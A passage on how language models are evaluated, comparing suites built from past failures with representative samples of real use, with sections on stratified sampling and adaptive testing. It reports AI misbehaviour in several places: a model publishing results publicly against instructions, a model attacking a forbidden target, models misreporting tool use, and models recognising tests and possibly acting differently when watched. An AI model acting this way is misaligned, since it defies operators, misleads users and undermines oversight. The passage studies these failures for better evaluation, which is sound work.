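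In the online shop described earlier, this split would have made the scores much easier to interpret. The managers saw version 2 at 93% and version 3 at 94%, on suites of 46 and 52 items. The 43 items that version 2 passed would have graduated to the regression suite. The three it failed and the six new items about cancelled orders would have formed a capability suite of nine, of which version 2 passes one. If version 3 passes the same 43 old items, it scores 43 out of 43 on the regression suite and six out of nine on the capability suite. The managers would have seen a large improvement on known weaknesses and no old faults returning, although some of that improvement comes from training on the items.

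The split also helps when a capability suite becomes too easy. Anthropic notes that as a suite nears saturation, only its hardest tasks remain unsolved, so a large improvement in the model barely changes the score. The code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new suite around agents. New failures might not have helped Qodo sooner, since failures on short tasks mostly lead to more tests of short tasks.

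### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

The hard conversations mentioned at the start of this section come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a harder set that replaced its saturated standard test. OpenAI introduced them with ChatGPT agent in 2025. The conversations draw on production data in several languages and, unlike those in the older set, run over many turns. A language model grades whether each response breaks OpenAI's policies.

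The GPT-5.5 card gives scores for four generations of models. Each figure is the percentage of responses that the grader did not find unsafe.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Violence | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
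| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |

The suite partly does what its builders wanted, since models still have plenty of room to improve on harassment and violence. But GPT-5.1 had already scored 95% or more in three of the nine categories, so even items chosen for their difficulty can quickly stop being informative. The simple average of the nine scores rises from 89.3% for GPT-5.1 to 93.7% for GPT-5.2 and then stops rising. OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 to be on par with GPT-5.4 and most of the declines to be statistically insignificant.

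The hate score fell from 94.3% to 86.8% because of a fault in the test. OpenAI investigated and found that the failures came from requests to translate hateful content, and its policies allow such translations. Without that investigation, the company might have trained GPT-5.5 to refuse legitimate requests.

Later releases are harder to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merged hate and harassment into one category and renamed violence "gore". OpenAI found GPT-5.6 similar to its predecessors except on gore. By the time of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI was reporting a "safe completion rate" that covers a model's actions as well as its words. Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure. OpenAI warned readers not to compare these results with scores from older cards, because policies, graders and datasets had changed.

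OpenAI also measured how often Astra refused harmless requests and found improvement on both counts. The second measurement matters because a model can improve on a suite of unsafe responses simply by becoming more restrictive, as Dinan's classifier shows. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still reported the tests on challenging prompts.

### Tests built from incidents

The Production Benchmarks collect many ordinary failures, but a developer can also build tests around a few serious ones. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Under monitoring, the model behaved in ways the existing tests had not covered. In one case OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it published them on a public website for code. OpenAI paused access, wrote adversarial tests based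 on these failures, and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reviews whole tasks instead of single actions.

OpenAI reports that improving on these incident-derived tests "led to safer behavior once deployed in production". If true, this gives supporters of failure-grown suites the evidence they need, because it connects better scores on collected failures with better behavior in new situations. But OpenAI published no figures for the claim. It had also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, added the monitor, and given users more control, so readers can't tell how much the tests contributed.

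OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. This is evidence that the monitor works on known kinds of failure. It doesn't show that the tests derived from the incidents predicted how the model would behave in other situations. Researchers have since studied that question directly with samples of real use.

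After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the forbidden target and Astra never did. OpenAI's system card also reports a separate simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop in misbehaviour was much smaller on this broader set of tasks than on the test modelled on the incident.

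The long-running model also shows a limit of the argument about foresight. When OpenAI's earlier models met an obstacle on the same task, they gave up on publishing the results. A suite grown from their failures would have contained no such case, because the fault appeared only when a model became persistent enough to keep trying. Collecting failures lets a developer test for faults that nobody predicted, but only after some model has shown them. OpenAI therefore pairs its tests with limited, monitored releases, so that new faults first appear where staff can see them and stop the model.

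## The case for testing on a representative sample instead

A suite built from a model's past failures shows how the model can go wrong, but not how often it will. Critics of these suites think a score should estimate a specific quantity, such as the share of next month's conversations that the model will get wrong. Such an estimate requires a sample in which every conversation had a known chance of being included.

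Suppose the online shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month. The team draws 2,000 at random, grades them, and finds 10 mistakes. The estimated failure rate is 0.5%, with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 0.8%. The team can't estimate this rate from the shop's own suite. Version 3 fails three of the suite's 52 items, or 6%, but adding another dozen kettle items would change that score even if the agent stayed the same.

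A model's failure rate on hard items can be very different from its rate in ordinary conversations. GPT-5.5's failure rate for harassment, for instance, was about 320 times as high on OpenAI's hard items, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such items "are not representative of average production traffic". A score on hard items could still be useful if it rose and fell with the real failure rate. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that it does, and there is one fairly direct test of whether it does.

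### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

Bowman and Dahl (2021) made the theoretical case in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, which they wrote partly in response to Dynabench. They shared its creators' complaints about standard benchmarks but disagreed with their remedy. They argued that examples on which current models fail are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, and they proposed four criteria instead.

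First, a benchmark should be valid, meaning that if one system clearly beats another, that is strong evidence that it is better at the task. The items therefore have to cover the full range of language people use in that setting. Second, the answer key should be right, and builders should discard or specially handle items on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether eating a burrito implies eating a sandwich. Third, the benchmark should have enough statistical power to detect any meaningful difference between models. Finally, it should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them. Bowman and Dahl doubted that a single dataset could guarantee this, and suggested reporting separate bias tests beside the main score.

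Advocates of representative samples mainly object that adversarial collection makes a test less valid. Keeping only the items that a source model fails removes the skills it has already mastered from the test. If a shop tested its model only on past failures, a new version that could no longer handle ordinary refunds would lose no points.

The selection also favours models that make different mistakes from the source model. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of ordinary questions wrong, but rarely the same ones. On a benchmark of A's failures, A scores zero and B scores close to 100%, because the benchmark contains few of the questions that B gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl feared that this would give researchers a reason to build models that are "different without being better", for example by avoiding the data that the source model was trained on.

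Hard items improve statistical power. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same fraction of the errors, but they say detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data. The usual formula for two independent pass rates gives a factor nearer 12, which is still a large increase. Bowman and Dahl put the cost of 500,000 items with ten labels each at more than $1 million. They therefore want benchmarks that are much harder, much larger, or both. Adversarial collection supplies harder items, but they object to using one model's failures to decide which items are hard.

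Bowman and Dahl also had doubts about natural samples. For a task such as judging whether one sentence implies another, there is often no natural source of examples. And the questions people type into a product reflect what they think it can do. A company with a live chatbot mostly avoids the lack of examples, since its logs record the use it wants to describe. But those logs are still shaped by what users think the chatbot can do, and people bring new tasks when a stronger model arrives.

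They did see a use for adversarial methods in occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Each system would face its own attackers, and researchers would still measure everyday progress on a conventional benchmark.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches in June 2026. A developer can't sample conversations with a model it hasn't released, so they used recent conversations with the previous model. They drew user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders checked each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looked for new kinds. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the share after release. Once the model was released, the same graders scored real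 conversations with it to check the forecast.

They call this deployment simulation, and they applied it to the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were unsafe content, and the other nine were mostly deceptive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it represents only part of how people use these models.

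The rival forecast came from the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The benchmarks cover nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. For each, Williams and colleagues asked whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common than with the previous model.

| Change in the real rate | Random sample right | Past-failure prompts right |
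| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| At least 1.5-fold, leaving out extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All comparisons | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The first row is the study's headline result, but it is less decisive than it looks, because three of the past-failure prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of those items, so the prompts predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted that as wrong each time. This is a real fault, because a suite that no longer elicits unsafe replies can't show whether a model is getting better or worse. The random sample also provided little evidence on extremism. Its forecasts ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000 replies, which is at most about four replies in a sample of 200,000, so it may have been right partly by luck.

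With extremism excluded, the sample's lead rests on two comparisons, both about helping with violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the real rate of such replies fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The sample correctly predicted a fall, but the share of unsafe replies on the past-failure prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The past-failure prompts also predicted the wrong direction between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When the real rate changed a lot, the past-failure prompts were never right where the sample was wrong, but a lead of two in ten could easily be chance. For small changes, neither method did much better than guessing.

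### Predicting the rate itself

A score on past-failure prompts isn't a rate, so Williams and colleagues had to convert it. For each category, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the real rate for three earlier models, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and some predictions were poor. For non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 and the representative sample gave 12.0, while the real rate was 11.4.

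The sample's forecast was better in six of the nine categories, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). That count includes a correction made after the team had seen the outcomes, when they found an error that had made the past-failure estimates look worse than they should. Before the correction, the sample's forecast was better in eight categories. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmatory.

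A much simpler forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was under the previous model, held up better. The sample beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower, so the study's main preregistered hypothesis failed.

Williams and colleagues reply that the sample did better than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. That comparison favors the sample, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected for having changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be. The better argument for the sample is that it can give warning of an increase, which a forecast of no change never can. The rate at which models lied about their tools rose from 65 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2 to 206.8 under GPT-5.4, and the forecast from the sample was 198.2.

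The sample's forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team had generated replies with different software from the live product, and has since fixed that. Simulation errors are easier to fix than errors caused by a change in what users ask for, but a developer who saw only the forecast could not have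 spotted this one.

Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold.

The simulation is also relevant to the argument that nobody can foresee every fault. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no collection of earlier models' failures would have included it. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have caught it before release. This is only one fairly common fault, and they looked for it in hindsight, but it shows that collecting past failures isn't the only way to find faults that nobody predicted.

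### What the sample represents

A sample represents only the use it was drawn from, and that use changes. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Predictions based on the old conversations still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, slightly better than chance. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the predictions were worst where current use had moved furthest from WildChat, especially in technical and agentic work.

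Agents are harder to replay for another reason. If the shop's new agent looks up an order that the old agent never opened, the saved conversation has no database result for that lookup. Running an untested agent on the live database could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model compared each simulated session with its original and tried to identify the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A small team could copy the idea with a snapshot of its database, but OpenAI's version takes far more work than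 rerunning a stored list of items.

### Tests that models recognise

Real conversations have another advantage, because models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. A monitor also checked the model's private reasoning for signs that it was reasoning about how people would oversee or grade its work.

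| Source of the transcript | Labelled as a test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Recognising a mathematics contest probably does little harm, since the model has to solve the problem anyway. The danger is greater in tests of honesty or obedience, where a model could pass by behaving well only when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. This awareness can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one long training run in which the rate of this awareness rose from 2% in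 an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

This evidence counts against handcrafted tests more than against stored failures. The comparison didn't include the past-failure prompts, which come from real ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI says its tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. Variants may be more exposed to it. A customer's real message about her broken kettle looks like real use, but five versions of it written by a language model might not. A team could check by mixing its variants with real conversations and asking a model which ones are tests.

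### Failures too rare to sample

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is bad at finding rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Finding no failures is also weaker reassurance than it seems. If a team grades n random conversations and finds none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the shop's 2,000 sampled conversations reveals another customer's address, the agent could still be leaking addresses in 0.15% of conversations, or 150 times a month.

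Some failures are rare because a model misbehaves only occasionally when given the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful reply when the model answered each request 10,000 times. A method that regenerates one reply per conversation will seldom catch such failures.

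OpenAI therefore describes deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial tests. For severe and very rare harms, the case for testing on collected failures is stronger, because a failure's exact frequency matters only once a developer knows it can happen.

### Oversampling failures and correcting for it

A team can use the same sample to find many failures and estimate the failure rate if it deliberately oversamples the conversations most likely to fail and records by how much. Suppose the customer has several recent orders in 2% of the shop's conversations, and the agent gets 20% of these wrong but only 0.1% of the others. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 40 of the risky conversations and about 10 failures in all. The team instead draws 1,000 conversations at random from each group.

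| Group | Share of all conversations | Failures in 1,000 | Share × failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several recent orders | 2% | 200 | 0.02 × 20% = 0.400% |
| All others | 98% | 1 | 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.098% |

The raw failure rate in this sample is about 10%, which doesn't correspond to any real rate in the shop's business. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.400% + 0.098%, or about 0.5%, the true rate. The team now has 201 failures to study instead of about 10, and the standard error falls from 0.16 to 0.10 percentage points. A purely random sample would need about 4,800 conversations to match that precision.

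Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If group p contains N_p of the N conversations, and the team grades n_p of those and finds s_p failures, the estimated failure rate is the sum over groups of (N_p/N) × (s_p/n_p). The team has to form the groups from something it can see before grading, such as the number of orders, and every conversation needs some chance of selection.

The method's obvious weakness is that each failure among the ordinary conversations counts 49 times as much as one among the risky ones. If the team had found two ordinary failures instead of one, the estimate would have risen from 0.5% to 0.6%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in a related method, where the estimate becomes unstable if a few failures carry most of the weight.

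On real data, weighting can correct well for a skewed sample. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports a security survey of skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The sample deliberately overrepresented skills with bundled scripts and rare kinds of vulnerability. The raw vulnerability rate in the sample was 38.7%. Weighting reduced it to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan found across the full collection.

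*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible version, which Pinterest has used every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from an existing model, with a small constant added so that no item has a zero chance. The estimate then divides each item's weight by its chance of selection. For the same amount of grading, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but very heavy use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did.

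Dobi and colleagues also show how much a grader's mistakes matter when violations are rare. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of everything it flags is a false alarm. When the grader's error rates are known, a formula corrects for them: true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f), where f is the share of harmless items it flags and r is the share of real violations it catches.

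OpenAI's forecasts have the same problem. GPT-5.4's measured rate of helping with violent crime was 15.9 per 100,000 replies, and a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce 10 of those 15.9. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so such errors partly cancel when they compare a forecast with the outcome, but the absolute rates are less certain.

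Even with the correction, the best sample for finding failures may be a poor one for estimating their rate. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares 13 ways of choosing 200 test cases for models that classify computer code. On one task, judging whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the most aggressive method found about 97 failures and random sampling found about 41. But its accuracy estimates were typically off by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for random sampling. A milder method beat random sampling on both counts, with about 58 failures and an error of 1.9 points, but its estimates were far worse than random sampling's on the other two tasks. A team should therefore try its sampling method on data it has already graded before relying on it.

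A team can also skew the model instead of the inputs. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, then weighted each reply to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary replies would usually contain no failures. The method misses any failure that the altered model rarely produces, and it estimates the risk for a given request but doesn't measure how often users make that request.

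None of these corrections can turn an existing failure-grown suite into a representative sample. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that, in theory, the most efficient sample for estimating a failure rate contains only failures. A suite of stored failures resembles that sample, but correcting for how its items were selected requires knowing each item's chance of selection. In the theoretical scheme, that chance depends on the overall failure rate, which is what the team is trying to estimate. For a complaint that happened to reach the support desk, nobody knows the chance.

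A team can still use past failures to decide where to sample more heavily. The shop learned from the kettle complaint that the agent struggles when a customer has several recent orders. It can count such customers in its database, draw extra conversations from that group at random, and weight the results by the group's real share.

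## The case for a calibrated item bank, from educational testing

Educational testers can compare two people whose exams had no question in common, because they know how hard each question is from the answers of many earlier test-takers. This method doesn't require weighting questions by their chance of selection, which nobody can do for stored failures.

On this view, a test suite can change from round to round and still measure well if its builders know the properties of every item and control who has seen it. With calibrated items, the online shop's managers could have adjusted for the difficulty of the new items when comparing one version's score with the next.

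### Ability and difficulty on one scale

In the two-parameter version of item response theory, the chance that a test-taker passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. By convention, zero on the scale is the average ability of the group that took the items first, and one unit is the standard deviation of ability in that group.

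A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If a is 1, a test-taker one unit above the item passes 73% of the time, and one three units above it passes 95% of the time. If a is 2, a test-taker one unit above the item passes 88% of the time.

Under this formula, the same ability can produce very different scores. If every item has a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 should pass about 73% of a suite whose items have a difficulty of 0, but only 50% of a suite whose items have a difficulty of 1.

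A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds the chance that a weak test-taker gets the item right by guessing.

### How much one answer tells

Testers also use the formula to work out how much an answer reveals about ability. Let u be 1 if the test-taker passes the item and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is u log P + (1 − u) log(1 − P). Since P changes with ability at the rate aP(1 − P), the derivative of that logarithm with respect to θ simplifies to a(u − P). Statisticians define the information in an answer as the variance of this derivative. The variance of u is P(1 − P), so the information is

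I = a²P(1 − P)

If the answers are independent given ability, the total information is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total. The table gives examples for items with a discrimination of 1.

| Chance of passing | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
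| 50% | 0.2500 | 45 |
| 80% | 0.1600 | 70 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 234 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1,123 |

An item that a model passes half the time gives testers about five times as much information as one it passes 95% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, versus 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). This supports one idea behind failure-grown suites, that a mature model needs harder items.

But a pass rate near 50% doesn't guarantee that an item is informative. If a faulty grader accepts half of all answers at random, every model passes the item half the time, so the item has zero discrimination and gives no information about ability. Distinguishing this item from a good one requires results from several models of different ability.

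### An adaptive test, step by step

A test with fixed questions wastes many of them, because strong test-takers find most of them easy and weak ones find most of them too hard. An adaptive test chooses each question according to the answers so far. A well-documented example is the computerized version of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, the US military's enlistment exam. The technical bulletin *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation* describes how it works.

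The builders first calibrated the bank. Large samples of applicants answered the candidate questions, and statisticians estimated each question's difficulty, discrimination and guessing rate from the answers.

Everyone starts with the same estimate, the average ability. The computer looks up the unused question that is most informative at that level and presents it. After each answer, it updates the estimate by combining the answers so far with the spread of ability in the calibration group.

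Suppose this spread is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every question has a discrimination of 1. If a test-taker passes a first question of difficulty 0, her estimated ability rises from 0 to about 0.40. The next question has a difficulty near 0.40. If she fails it, her estimate drops to about 0.07, so the third question is easier than the second.

The military's test stops after 10 or 15 questions in each subject, or when time runs out. Other adaptive tests continue until the standard error is small enough, so some people answer more questions than others.

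In simulations, 15 adaptive vocabulary questions were slightly more reliable than 35 questions on paper (0.912 against 0.902). Reliability here is the correlation between the same simulated people's scores on two sittings. Simulated people follow the statistical model exactly, but real people almost certainly don't, according to the bulletin. The typical reduction in questions is probably smaller. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites an adaptive reading test that matched the reliability of 125 random questions with 75, or 40% fewer.

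The test's builders had asked for questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, and ended up with very easy and very hard ones that the computer never chose. In two subjects they had too few questions in the middle, where most applicants are, and had to add more. Adding whatever questions are available can enlarge a bank without making it more precise.

### Limiting how often an item appears

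Always choosing the most informative question soon makes the best items the most widely known. Everyone starts with the same estimate, so everyone gets the same first question and one of the same two second questions.

In 1985, Sympson and Hetter developed a remedy for the military's test. The testers set a maximum share of test-takers who may see any one question, then give each question a number K between 0 and 1. When the computer selects a question, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and asks the question only if that number is no larger than K. Otherwise it sets the question aside for that person and tries the next most informative one.

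Testers find the K values by simulation. They begin with K = 1 for every question, give the test to simulated people, and count how often the computer selects each question. If it selects a question for 60% of the people and the limit is one third, the new K is 0.333/0.6, or about 0.56. Holding that question back makes the computer select others more often, so the testers repeat the simulation until the rates settle.

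For the military's reading test, the limit was set so that no question should go to more than one third of test-takers. In the first simulation, the most-used question went to all 1,900 simulated people. That share fell to 54% in the second, 41% in the third and 36% in the fourth, and then stayed close to 35%. The limit makes scores somewhat less precise, because people don't always get the most informative question.

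This method controls how often an item appears, but it can't stop a group of people from pooling what they remember. If a question appears in a third of all tests, the chance that at least one of 20 people sees it is about 99.97%. Limiting the question to one test in ten only lowers that chance to about 88%.

### How Kaplan memorised the GRE

In 1994 a group of about that size did pool what its members remembered. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) had introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the American graduate-school entrance test, in November 1993. People could take it almost any day, because in theory no two would get the same exam.

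Judge Motz (1997) gives the fullest account in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. In the second half of 1994, 22 employees of Kaplan, a test-preparation company, took the exam and reported the questions they remembered. Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), Kaplan told ETS that its staff had collected 70% to 80% of the questions on the computerized exam.

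ETS had known of the risk. FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardized testing, draws on documents from the court case in *ETS and Test Cheating*. A year before the launch, two ETS test developers had written that groups might memorise parts of the pool and combine what they remembered. ETS still used a single pool of questions for about the first ten months, then replaced it with another. In May 1994 it had assured the New York State Senate that it used many pools at once.

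After Kaplan showed ETS the list in December, ETS suspended the exam for the last week of the month. It offered the exam for only three weeks in January 1995, then for two or three weeks a month through August. It began rotating several pools and sped up the writing of new ones. It also studied how much different tests overlapped, how easily people could memorise questions, how much foreknowledge raised scores, and how to spot suspicious answer patterns.

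ETS also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that the companies settled in January 1998. Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again. By then the judge had found that Kaplan was right about the flaw and that ETS had corrected it.

The formula for ability assumes that a correct answer reflects ability, but someone who has seen the question may only be remembering the answer. The most informative questions are also the most worth memorising. ETS's main remedy was to write more questions, which is expensive. An opinion article in Education Week (1995) estimated that an adaptive program needs "thousands upon thousands" of questions, compared with fewer than 500 new ones a year for a paper test.

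### Adaptive tests of language models

Language models have already answered many of the same benchmark questions, and public leaderboards store the results item by item, so researchers can calibrate an existing benchmark without running a new pilot test.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) calibrated six benchmarks with the two-parameter formula, using answers from 102 models. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during training. At each point, they repeatedly gave the model the most informative remaining question, a method they call Fluid Benchmarking.

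They compared it with a random set of questions scored in two ways, by the share of correct answers and by estimated ability. To check validity, they measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same skill. To check stability, they measured how much the score changed from one training checkpoint to the next. Lower numbers are better in both columns of results.

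| Questions | Method | Distance between ranks | Jumpiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Random, share correct | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 | Random, estimated ability | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Random, share correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| 100 | Random, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| 100 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Random, share correct | 9.1 | 10.2 |
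| 500 | Random, estimated ability | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 |

With 100 questions, most of the gain in validity comes from accounting for difficulty in the scoring, and most of the gain in stability comes from choosing the questions adaptively. With 500 questions, the gain in validity almost disappears. So a team with a small suite that changes often has the most to gain from calibrated scoring, even if it never builds an adaptive test.

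Fluid Benchmarking also avoided mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the method rarely chooses them.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. Their system, ATLAS, uses the three-parameter model and results from more than 3,000 language models. It picks at random from the five most informative questions, so that it doesn't use the same ones every time, and stops when the standard error is low enough.

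On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 questions in the item bank, ATLAS needed an average of 41 questions to estimate a model's ability with a typical error of 0.157. A random set of 100 questions had an error of 0.240. The advantage was smaller for predicting the share of correct answers on the whole benchmark, where ATLAS was off by 2.0 percentage points and the random set by 2.4. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, ATLAS used 48 questions and did slightly worse than 100 random ones (2.3 points against 2.1). ATLAS therefore needs roughly half as many questions as a random set of 100 for similar accuracy. Li and colleagues report a reduction of up to 90%, but that is relative to running whole benchmarks.

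Comparisons between benchmarks provide better evidence that the ability scale measures something real. Models' ranks on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreed better with their ranks on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions when the researchers ranked them by ability instead of by the share of questions answered correctly. The rank correlation was 0.738 using ability and 0.504 using the share correct.

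ATLAS also kept item exposure below 12%, meaning that each question went to fewer than 12% of the models. But the benchmarks are public, so this doesn't keep the questions out of training data.

Neither system was calibrated for models much stronger than those on the old leaderboards. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the typical error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Hofmann and colleagues point out a more basic limit. If no calibration model solved a question, the method can establish only that the question is very hard. All such questions receive about the same top difficulty, and a new model stronger than the old ones will soon be answering mostly these questions. Builders therefore have to keep recalibrating with new models.

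### Predicting difficulty and writing items to order

Calibrating a new question usually means giving it to many test-takers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict its difficulty from the text instead, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. They used 22 datasets, 172 models and 217,268 questions. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers representing its content, and a second model learns to predict difficulty from those numbers. Truong and colleagues report that the predictions worked about as well as ordinary calibration while using far fewer resources.

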